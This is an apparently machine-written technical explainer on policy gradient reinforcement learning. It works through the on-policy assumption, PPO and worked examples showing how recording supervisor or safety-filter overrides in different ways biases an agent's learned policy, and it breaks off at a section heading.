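# Policy gradient methods and the on-policy assumption: what happens to learning when someone else chooses the action

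## How policy gradient methods learn from their own actions

Policy gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent picks its actions at random, with probabilities set by a rule that has adjustable parameters. The algorithm then shifts the parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Engineers use these methods to train walking robots, game-playing programs and large language models.

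The mathematics of policy gradient methods assumes that the agent's current policy chose the actions in the training data. Learning under this condition is called on-policy learning. In practice, someone or something else often chooses the action, as when a human operator gives an order, a safety filter blocks a dangerous manoeuvre, a teacher takes the wheel, or a stronger model writes part of an answer. When the agent trains on such actions, the usual proof that training improves it no longer applies. How much goes wrong depends on which step of the proof fails.

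### States, actions and the objective

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a next state $s_{t+1}$. A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The model also includes a distribution $p_0$ over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also requires bounded rewards and episodes of at most $T$ steps.

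The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. When there is a short list of possible actions, the network outputs one number per action, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For continuous actions such as motor torques, the network usually outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. In both cases, the probabilities change smoothly with $\theta$.

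The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from that step on, $G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$. The objective $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of a whole episode, $\mathbb{E}[G_0]$, when $\pi_\theta$ chooses every action. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The advantage, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

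### From objective to gradient

Gradient ascent needs $\nabla J$, the direction in parameter space in which expected return rises fastest. (All gradients here are with respect to $\theta$.) The difficulty is that the rewards come out of an environment whose workings the agent does not know. The way round it, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in the same order, starts from the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$, meaning one complete run of states, actions and rewards:

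$$p_\theta(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t). \tag{1}$$

The objective is the sum of $p_\theta(\tau)\,G_0(\tau)$ over all possible trajectories. Once a run has happened its return is a fixed number, so the parameters affect only the probabilities:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, G_0(\tau). \tag{2}$$

This is correct but useless as it stands. The weights $\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$ are not probabilities, and running the agent and averaging can only estimate a sum whose weights are. The log-derivative identity fixes that. The derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, so $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and

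$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\, G_0(\tau). \tag{3}$$

The logarithm turns the product in (1) into a sum. Neither $p_0$ nor $P$ contains $\theta$, so their gradients are zero and the environment's dynamics drop out:

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t). \tag{4}$$

Each term on the right is a score, the gradient of the log-probability of one action. The agent can compute it from its own network without knowing anything about the environment. Putting (4) into (3) gives an expectation, which an average over $N$ recorded runs can estimate:

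$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\!\left[G_0 \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_0^{(i)} \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)}\big). \tag{5}$$

The on-policy assumption enters at the approximation sign in line (5). Everything before it is algebra. Replacing the expectation with an average over recorded runs is legitimate only if each run turns up with frequency $p_\theta(\tau)$, and that requires $\pi_\theta$, with its present parameters, to have drawn every action. If some other rule $\beta$ drew them, the same average settles on

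$$\sum_\tau p_\beta(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\,G_0(\tau).$$

This is also a gradient, but of the log-probability that the agent's policy assigns to $\beta$'s actions, weighted by the return. When returns are positive, following this gradient makes the agent imitate $\beta$, more strongly on runs with higher returns.

### Why the average score is zero

The estimate in (5) is unbiased but very noisy, because one number, the return of the entire run, multiplies the score of every action in it. The standard ways of cutting the noise all lean on one fact. Under the current policy, the score in any state averages to zero:

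$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0. \tag{6}$$

The probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. If we weight each action's relative change in probability by how often the policy takes that action, the changes add up to zero.

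One consequence concerns rewards that arrived before step $t$. The action at $t$ cannot have influenced them, and given the history up to that point they are constants, so by (6) their product with the score averages to zero. Dropping them leaves only the return from $t$ onwards, and the result is REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t), \tag{7}$$

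where $\alpha$ is the step size. The agent plays one episode, computes the return after each action, and moves the parameters to make each action more likely in proportion to that return.

The other consequence is that the algorithm can subtract a baseline, a reference value $b(s)$, from the return. Suppose two actions lead to returns of 101 and 99. Plain REINFORCE strongly raises the probability of whichever action is sampled, so the small difference between them shows only after many samples. With a baseline of 100, the returns become $+1$ and $-1$, and the updates favor the better action from the start. The subtraction changes the expected update by $-b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which is zero by (6) as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. Lehmann shows, under the simplifying assumption that the score and the return are independent, that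 the baseline with the least variance is the value $V_\pi(s)$. The return minus that baseline is then a sample of the advantage.

$V_\pi$ is not known in advance, so most modern algorithms learn an estimate of it alongside the policy. The estimate is called the critic, and methods that train both are called actor-critic methods. The critic also lets the algorithm update without waiting for all later rewards. It can use $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ instead, where $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ replaces the discounted rewards after $r_t$ with the critic's estimate. This reduces the noise further but introduces bias while the critic is inaccurate.

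All of this fails when another rule $\beta$ picks the actions, because the sum in (6) then has the wrong weights. For a softmax policy with one free parameter per action, the average score under $\beta$ has component $\beta(a\mid s) - \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for action $a$, so it is zero only where the two rules agree. Where they differ, a baseline or a constant reward changes the average update. A constant positive reward contains no information about which action is better, yet it pushes the agent towards actions that $\beta$ chooses more often than $\pi_\theta$ does. Even with only two actions, this push can turn the whole update in the wrong direction.

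### The policy gradient theorem

Line (5) treats a run as a single object, which hides the fact that the on-policy assumption does two separate jobs. The policy gradient theorem separates them. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, showed that the gradient has a form suited to estimation from experience, with a learned action-value or advantage function as an aid. In the discounted setting it reads

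$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\, Q_\pi(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s), \qquad \rho_\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi_\theta). \tag{8}$$

The quantity $\rho_\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted.

The proof differentiates the value function and unrolls the result. Lehmann gives it in full for continuous spaces without discounting, assuming that the policy and its action values have bounded gradients; the discrete version is shorter. Since $V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) Q_\pi(s,a)$, the product rule gives

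$$\nabla V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q_\pi(s,a) + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla Q_\pi(s,a).$$

Write $\phi(s)$ for the first sum. For the second, an action value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and neither the reward for a given action nor the transition probabilities depend on $\theta$. So $\nabla Q_\pi(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nabla V_\pi(s')$, and therefore

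$$\nabla V_\pi(s) = \phi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s \to s' \mid \pi_\theta)\, \nabla V_\pi(s').$$

The same expression applies to $\nabla V_\pi(s')$ on the right. Substituting it repeatedly gives $\phi$ at the first state, plus $\gamma\phi$ averaged over the states one step later, plus $\gamma^2\phi$ averaged over the states two steps later, and so on until the episode ends. Averaging over starting states and grouping terms by state gives $\nabla J = \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\,\phi(s)$, and applying the log-derivative identity inside $\phi$ gives (8).

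Surprisingly, the formula contains no derivative of $\rho_\pi$, even though changing the policy also changes which states the agent reaches. The agent doesn't have to compute how its parameters affect which states it will visit, provided that it samples states at the rate it actually visits them.

The inner sum in (8) therefore requires actions within a state to occur with the policy's own probabilities, which fails when an operator overrides the agent in state $s$. The outer sum requires states to occur as often as the policy would reach them. An override breaks this condition too, because it changes how often the agent reaches other states, including those where nobody interferes. For example, a robot whose safety filter always steers it away from a ledge collects no data from the ledge, even if it acts freely everywhere else. Overrides also affect estimates of $Q_\pi$. A recorded return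 is a fair sample of the policy's action value only if the policy made all the later choices as well, so an override at step 50 also distorts the return that the algorithm credits to the agent's free choice at step 10.

The target policy is the one the algorithm is improving, and the behaviour policy is the one that produced the actions in the data. A method is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. Lehmann notes that the distinction is less clear in practice, because some nominally on-policy implementations update the policy before they have processed all the data from the previous version.

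The classical correction for a mismatch is the importance weight, the probability of an action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy, $w = \pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\beta(a\mid s)$. Multiplying each sample by $w$ turns an average under $\beta$ into an average under $\pi_\theta$: $\sum_a \beta\,(\pi_\theta/\beta)\, f = \sum_a \pi_\theta f$. This works only if $\beta$ can take every action that $\pi_\theta$ might take, a condition called coverage. A single weight corrects only the choice of action in one state. Correcting the distribution of states as well requires the product of the weights from all earlier steps, and the variance of that product can become very large over long runs.

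### What the theory guarantees

On-policy data makes the update direction right on average, but convergence requires further conditions. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, restate the standard result that, with unbiased gradient estimates, a smooth objective and a suitable schedule of step sizes, the policy converges almost surely to a local optimum. A suitable schedule is usually one where the steps shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. Strictly, the argument guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, which may be a saddle point instead of a local optimum. Sutton and colleagues proved that a version of the method using a learned approximation of the values converges to a locally optimal policy, a new result at the time.

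Policy gradient methods are guaranteed to reach the best policy only in special cases. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier results and adds new ones. When a softmax policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state, and the algorithm has the exact gradient, the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates, though the constant factor can grow exponentially with the number of states. The paper studies sampled gradients in a problem with a single state and noiseless rewards, where the ordinary softmax policy gradient still converges in probability to the best action.

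Mei and colleagues also analyze the natural policy gradient, a faster variant that rescales each step to suit the geometry of probability distributions. It converges exponentially fast with exact gradients, but with on-policy samples it has a positive probability of settling permanently on a bad action. This can happen because sampling an action raises its probability, which makes the agent sample it more often and raises its probability further. They prove that an algorithm limited to its own samples has to trade speed against certainty of reaching the optimum, and that outside information about which actions are best would lift this restriction. The proof that the gradient estimate is unbiased therefore requires on-policy data, but relying on that data can also keep an agent repeating a bad action, so an outsider who forces it to try others could in principle help.

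Implementations depart from the theory even when nobody interferes with the agent's actions. Most software keeps the $\gamma$ inside the return in (7) but drops the factor $\gamma^t$ in front, because that factor makes late steps in an episode count for almost nothing. Nota and Thomas proved that the resulting direction is not the gradient of any function. In their two-state example, the agent starts in the first state and reaches the second with probability $p(\theta_1)$. There it takes the only rewarded action, worth 1, with probability $q(\theta_2)$. The objective is $\gamma p q$, so the true gradient is $(\gamma p' q,\ \gamma p q')$, while the update without $\gamma^t$ follows $(\gamma p' q,\ p q')$. If this were a gradient, the derivative of its first component with respect to $\theta_2$ would equal the derivative of its second with respect to $\theta_1$. These derivatives are $\gamma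 p'q'$ and $p'q'$, which are equal only if $\gamma = 1$.

In a second example, the common update leads to the worst available policy, whether or not one discounts the rewards. Nota and Thomas checked the policy gradient algorithms in the popular stable-baselines library and found that every implementation dropped the factor. Only one of the eight associated papers acknowledged the omission. In the terms of (8), this error gives states the wrong weight but doesn't change how actions are chosen within each state, so the average score is still zero and baselines remain harmless. An override changes both the weight of states and the choice of actions within them.

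### PPO and slightly old data

REINFORCE uses each batch of data for one update and then throws it away, because after the update the data comes from an outdated policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets more out of a batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a simple loop: run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, freeze a copy of it as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, make several passes of gradient ascent over the batch, then discard the batch and start again. From the second gradient step onwards the data is off-policy, if only slightly. PPO compensates with an importance weight between the two versions, $w_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$, and maximises

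$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\min\big(w_t\,\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \tag{9}$$

where $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. The subscript on the expectation, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) writes out explicitly, is the on-policy assumption in a relaxed form: states and actions must come from the old policy. (The discount factor is missing here as well. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) keeps a $\gamma^t$ in its version of the objective.)

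Clipping has no effect at the start of an update, when $w_t = 1$ for every sample and the gradient of (9) is the ordinary policy gradient. As the probability of an action with a positive advantage rises, $w_t$ grows. Once $w_t$ exceeds 1.2, the minimum in (9) is the clipped term, which is constant, so the sample stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens for an action with a negative advantage once $w_t$ falls below 0.8. If an update has moved an action's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the sample still contributes a gradient that can reverse the change.

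A lower bound on the improvement that one update brings, which Murphy quotes, explains why the new policy has to stay close to the old one:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w\,A_{\text{old}}\big] - \frac{2\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{old}})\big].$$

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, and $C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. The first term covers what the importance weight can correct. The second is a penalty that is needed because the states still come from the old policy, and it can be large. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $C$ is 19,800, compared with 100 for the gain. PPO does not correct the state distribution and relies on the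 two policies being nearly the same.

Experiments by Schulman and colleagues suggest that even slightly stale data can cause trouble. They trained on seven simulated robotics tasks for a million steps each, with three random seeds, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With the importance weight but no clipping or other restraint, the average score was $-0.39$, because on one task the agent ended up far worse than random. With clipping at 0.2 the average was 0.82, and the best variant that penalized policy change instead of clipping averaged 0.74. The importance weight alone was therefore not enough, though noisy advantage estimates may have contributed to the failure along with the stale states.

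Clipping removes the incentive to move $w_t$ out of its range but does not prevent it from leaving. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns against treating clipping as a hard limit or a safety guarantee.

PPO also doesn't check who chose the action. If an operator replaces the agent's proposed action, the log may store the executed action with the old policy's probability for it. Then $w_t = 1$ at the start of the update, as it does for any other sample. This is inside the clipping range, so the operator's choice counts in full as the agent's own. If the log instead stores the operator's probability, which is 1 for a direct order, and the agent gave that action a 1% chance, $w_t$ starts at 0.01, far below the clipping range. When the order turns out well ($\hat A_t > 0$), the minimum in (9) selects the unclipped term, and the agent learns a little from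 it. When the order turns out badly ($\hat A_t < 0$), the minimum selects the constant $0.8\hat A_t$, whose gradient is zero, so the agent learns nothing.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Some algorithms avoid the issue by never differentiating a policy. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains that in value learning, the network predicts the return of each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction. Q-learning moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Sarsa instead uses the target $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action actually taken next. Q-learning is off-policy because its target does not depend on who chose $a$ or who will choose next, so an ordered action is as good a data point as one the agent chose freely. Sarsa is on-policy,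 so if a supervisor often takes over in state $s'$, the supervisor's actions enter the target, and the learned values describe the agent and supervisor acting together. Q-learning still needs coverage, since an action that nobody takes in a state leaves no outcome to learn from.

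## A two-action example: four ways to record an overridden action

The smallest case in which an override causes a problem has one state, two actions and episodes of a single step. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.5. The agent picks A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so raising the policy's only parameter, $\theta$, makes A more likely. The score is $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B. The expected return is $p + 0.5(1-p)$, and its gradient is $0.5\,p(1-p)$.

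At $p = 0.5$ the true gradient is therefore $+0.125$. On-policy samples have the same average. Half the steps are A and contribute $1 \times 0.5$ each, and the other half are B and contribute $0.5 \times (-0.5)$ each, so the average is $0.25 - 0.125 = 0.125$.

Now a supervisor forces B on a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of steps, regardless of what the agent proposed. The agent executes A with probability $(1-q)p$. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5, it executes A on a quarter of steps and B on the rest. The programmer has to decide what to record in the training data when the proposed and executed actions differ.

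### Recording the executed action

The simplest log stores what happened: the action that the agent carried out and the reward that followed. If the algorithm treats every logged action as the agent's own choice, the expected update is

$$(1-q)p\cdot 1\cdot(1-p)\;-\;\big[1-(1-q)p\big]\cdot 0.5\cdot p \;=\; p\Big[(1-q)\big(1-\tfrac{p}{2}\big)-\tfrac12\Big]. \tag{10}$$

At $p = q = 0.5$ this equals $-0.0625$. The agent becomes less likely to choose the better action, even though every reward in the log is correct. Both rewards are positive, so each update raises the probability of the logged action, and B is logged three times as often as A.

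Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling*, show that chance alone can produce the same reversal. In their example, the policy picks two actions with equal probability, and their values are 20 and 15. If ten draws contain the better action four times and the worse one six times, the gradient estimate is proportional to $0.4 \times 20 - 0.6 \times 15 = -1$. (They call 20 and 15 advantages, but true advantages average to zero under the policy. Subtracting the mean of 17.5 would remove the reversal.) This error shrinks as the batch grows, but the supervisor's effect does not. They also point out that deliberately choosing whichever action is underrepresented can bring the data closer to the on-policy distribution than sampling from the policy does. The gradient depends on how often each action appears, and a supervisor does harm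 by changing those frequencies.

Setting the bracket in (10) to zero shows where training ends up:

$$p^\ast = 2 - \frac{1}{1-q}.$$

The bracket falls as $p$ rises, so the update is positive below $p^\ast$ and negative above it, and the policy settles at $p^\ast$. With no overrides, $p^\ast = 1$ and the agent learns always to choose A. At $q = 0.2$ it settles at $p = 0.75$, even if it started higher. At $q = 0.5$, $p^\ast$ reaches zero, and for any $q$ at or above this value the agent learns always to choose B. Its reward without overrides then falls from 0.75 per step before training to 0.5 afterwards.

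A theorem by Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, explains these resting points. It covers REINFORCE on data from a fixed behaviour policy $\mu$, with a constant baseline $V$ and no importance weights. When $V$ is no higher than the lowest reward, a softmax policy converges to probabilities proportional to $\mu(a)\,(r(a)-V)$. At $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.75$, the agent executes A on 60% of steps and B on 40%. Multiplying these by the rewards gives 0.6 and 0.2, so A's share of the total is again 0.75.

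Arnal and colleagues also prove that with a baseline below the average reward, training converges to a policy that earns at least as much as the behaviour policy. That holds here, since the supervised agent earns 0.8 per step and its policy alone would earn 0.875. In their scheme, collecting fresh data with each improved policy leads to the best action if the baseline is low enough. Here the supervisor adds the extra B's to every fresh batch, so the probability of the best action stops rising at 0.75.

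The other damage is to the baseline. Under the executed actions the average score is

$$(1-q)p(1-p) - \big[1-(1-q)p\big]p = -qp,$$

which is $-0.25$ at $p = q = 0.5$ instead of zero. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward therefore adds $0.25\,b$ to the expected update. A natural choice for $b$ is the average reward in the log, $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$, and it changes the update from $-0.0625$ to $+0.094$. Any baseline below 0.25 leaves the sign wrong. Adding 1 to both rewards, with no baseline, moves the update to $-0.3125$.

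With the average reward as baseline, the update becomes the covariance between reward and score. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gets the same kind of covariance by subtracting the average score from each score instead. In the example, the centered scores are 0.75 for A and $-0.25$ for B, and the update is again $+0.094$. A constant added to every reward then cancels, but the update is still the wrong size.

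With a good baseline, the sign is right for every $p$ and every $q$ below 1, but only because there are two actions. With three, the agent can still learn the wrong one. Suppose a fixed behaviour policy takes actions with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 on 10%, 50% and 40% of steps, so the average reward is 0.35. Arnal and colleagues prove that a baseline $V$ equal to this average makes the agent's policy concentrate on the action with the largest $\mu(a)\,(r(a)-V)$. The products are 0.065, 0.075 and $-0.14$, so the agent settles on the action with reward 0.5.

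### Recording the proposed action

The log can instead store the action the agent proposed and the reward that followed. When the agent proposes A, the reward is 1 in half of cases and 0.5 in the rest, so it averages 0.75. When the agent proposes B, the reward is always 0.5. The expected update is $p(1-p)(0.75-0.5) = +0.0625$.

The policy drew every proposal itself, so the average score is zero again and baselines are harmless. The supervisor has become part of the environment, like a gearbox that sometimes slips. In general the update is $0.5(1-q)\,p(1-p)$, which is exactly the gradient of

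$$J_{\text{sup}} = 0.5 + 0.5(1-q)p.$$

This is the return under supervision, which the agent can expect while the supervisor keeps intervening as before. The gradient of the return without supervision, which the agent can expect when it acts alone, is still $+0.125$. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) made the same distinction in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, where they trained a drone that an expert could take over and ran separate tests with and without takeovers.

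In the example so far, the returns with and without supervision both favor A and differ only in how strongly. When the supervisor reacts to the proposal, they may no longer both favor A. Suppose the supervisor replaces every B with A. Both proposals then give a reward of 1, so the update is zero and the policy stays at $p = 0.5$. The return under supervision is already at its maximum, but once the supervisor leaves, the agent's expected return is 0.75.

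The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each intervention. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) discusses this remedy for safety filters and gives the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions as a common penalty. With a penalty $c$ on each replaced B, the update becomes $0.25\,c$ and the agent learns to propose A.

The penalty also changes the agent's objective, which is an improvement only if the supervisor is right. Suppose an overcautious supervisor replaces 60% of proposals of A with B. Proposing A then averages 0.7, still more than B's 0.5. With a penalty of $c$ per override, A's average is $0.7 - 0.6c$, so any $c$ above one third teaches the agent to avoid the better action. If the supervisor intervenes at random, the penalty doesn't change the expected update, because it lowers the average reward of both proposals equally.

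*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared these ways of recording actions in simulated control tasks. As the example would suggest, recording proposals with a penalty worked best, while recording executed actions impaired training when the filter replaced unsafe actions outright, most visibly with PPO.

### Weighting the executed action

To get the gradient of the return without supervision, the algorithm can keep the executed action and multiply its contribution by the importance weight. The policy gives each action probability 0.5, and the agent executes them with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. The weights are therefore 2 for A and 2/3 for B:

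$$0.25\cdot 2\cdot 1\cdot 0.5 \;-\; 0.75\cdot\tfrac23\cdot 0.5\cdot 0.5 \;=\; 0.25 - 0.125 \;=\; +0.125.$$

This recovers the true gradient, and the weighted scores average to zero, so a baseline can only affect the noise.

However, the weights are correct only if $q$ is correct, and a human supervisor rarely states a probability of intervening. If the programmer believes the supervisor intervenes on 20% of steps when the true figure is 50%, the weights are 1.25 and 0.83, and the expected update is exactly zero.

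Practitioners cap the weights to limit noise, but capping also undoes part of the correction. With a cap of 1, A's weight falls from 2 to 1 and the update is again zero. The average weighted score is then $-0.125$, so the baseline again affects the update, and a baseline of 0.625 changes it from zero to $+0.078$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives the general rule, in which the baseline's effect depends on the gap between the full and capped weights.

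Weighting cannot correct the update when coverage fails, as it does at $q = 1$. The agent then never executes A, so the log contains only B, with a weight of 0.5. The weighted update is $-0.125$ without a baseline and zero with a baseline of 0.5. Neither value depends on A's reward, which could be 1 or 1,000. As $q$ approaches 1, the formula remains correct on average, but it relies on samples of A that become rarer and carry larger weights. At $q = 0.99$, A occurs on average once in 200 steps, with a weight of 100.

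### Dropping the overridden steps

A programmer could discard every step on which the supervisor intervened. With the supervisor who intervenes at random, half the steps remain, and the agent chose freely on all of them. The update is $0.5 \times 0.125 = +0.0625$ if each discarded step counts as zero, or the full $+0.125$ if the average includes only the remaining steps.

Wang and colleagues used this approach for their drone. They model the data as a mixture of the expert and the agent, where the expert takes over in state $s$ with probability $G(s)$. Differentiating the mixture multiplies each executed action's gradient term by $(1-G)\,\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{mix}}$, where $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixture's probability for that action. They do not know $G$, so they set this factor to 1 for free steps and 0 for overridden ones, and warn that the approximation can be poor unless $G$ is close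 to 0 or 1.

The approximation works better in the two-action example than that warning suggests. The exact factor is 1 for A and 1/3 for B. One third of the executed B's are free choices, so giving free choices a factor of 1 and overridden ones a factor of 0 also averages 1/3 for B. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same masking rule when a supervisor either always or never takes over in a given state. Overridden steps then contribute nothing, and free steps contribute the ordinary policy gradient.

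Both derivations assume that the decision to intervene depends only on the state. A safety filter usually looks at the proposal, and so does a human who watches a command appear on a screen before approving it. Return to the overcautious supervisor, who never interferes with B but blocks 60% of proposals of A. Of every 100 steps, the agent proposes A on 50 and B on 50. Twenty of the A's survive, and all 50 B's do:

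$$0.2\cdot 1\cdot 0.5 \;-\; 0.5\cdot 0.5\cdot 0.5 \;=\; -0.025.$$

Selection bias makes the sign wrong, even though the agent freely chose every action left in the data. The data include every proposal of B but omit most proposals of A, so the sample no longer reflects how often the policy proposes each action. If the supervisor blocks a fraction $k$ of A's, the update is $p(1-p)(0.5-k)$. For any $k$ above one half, the update is negative at every $p$, and the agent drifts toward choosing only B.

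Weighting each surviving A by $1/0.4 = 2.5$, the inverse of its chance of surviving, brings the update back to $+0.125$, but this again requires knowing the supervisor's rule.

The table gives the expected update under each supervisor at $p = 0.5$, without a baseline or penalty. The true gradient of the return without supervision is $+0.125$ in every case.

| Training data | B forced on half of all steps, at random | 60% of proposed A's replaced by B |
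|---|---|---|
| Executed action, unweighted | −0.0625 | −0.100 |
| Proposed action | +0.0625 | +0.050 |
| Executed action, correctly weighted | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Free steps only | +0.0625 | −0.025 |

Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both note that dropping steps also leaves the agent with almost no training where the supervisor usually takes over. Wang and colleagues added a term that makes the agent imitate the expert on overridden steps. This is sensible when the expert flies better than the agent. In the two-action example, the supervisor forces the worse action, so imitation pushes the agent toward lower reward. If the imitation term is the log-probability of the forced action times a coefficient $\alpha$, the update with random overrides is $0.0625 - 0.25\alpha$, which is negative for any $\alpha$ above 0.25.

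### Two steps: the override changes the states

With a single step, an override can distort only the choice of action. A second step adds the other two problems, the wrong mix of states and the wrong returns. In this example, the first choice gives no reward, but A leads to state Y and B leads to state Z. In Y, choosing A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. In Z, A gives 0 and B gives 0.5. The first choice has its own parameter. The second uses one parameter for both states, which crudely imitates a neural network that cannot fully distinguish them. At the start of training, A and B are equally likely at every choice.

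Left alone, the agent reaches Y and Z equally often. The gradient for the second parameter is $0.25 \times (0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5) = +0.0625$, in favor of A. Now the supervisor forces B on half of all first steps and never touches the second. The agent reaches Y on 25% of runs and Z on 75%, and the update for the second parameter becomes

$$0.25\,(0.25\cdot 1 - 0.75\cdot 0.5) = -0.03125.$$

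The agent made every second choice itself, so each one has an importance weight of 1, and weighting the second step by its own ratio changes nothing. Applying the first step's weight, which is 2 for runs through Y and 2/3 for runs through Z, restores the update to $+0.0625$. If the two states had separate parameters, both updates would keep the correct sign without this correction, but Y would get half its proper weight and Z one and a half times its proper weight. At $q = 1$ the agent would never reach Y, so training would leave its behavior there unchanged.

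When the supervisor acts at a later step, it changes the returns that follow the agent's earlier choices. Suppose the first step is free and the supervisor forces B on half of all visits to Y. The agent alone would earn 0.5 on average from Y and 0.25 from Z, so the update to the first parameter should be $0.25 \times (0.5 - 0.25) = +0.0625$. Under supervision, Y is worth only 0.25, the same as Z, so the update is zero. That update is correct for the return under supervision. To get the correct update for the return without supervision, the update for the first choice must include the weight from the second step. Counting the runs in which the agent chose A in Y twice brings the value of Y back to 0.5.

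Han and Hu describe the same division for language models, where each token is one action. Multiplying the weights of all the tokens together gives an unbiased gradient of the true objective, while weighting each token separately gives the gradient of the surrogate objective that PPO also uses.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves a sharper result for a broad class of updates that apply a single weight to a whole run. Unless the objective also penalizes distance from a reference policy, the expected update can be zero at the best policy only if, across runs whose return differs from the baseline, the weight at that policy is proportional to the product of the ratios from every step. In the one-step example without weights, at $q = 0.2$, an agent that has learned always to choose A gets an expected update of $-0.1$ from the executed actions, which pulls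 it away from the optimum.

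## Orders to an agent in a grid world: advice built into the policy

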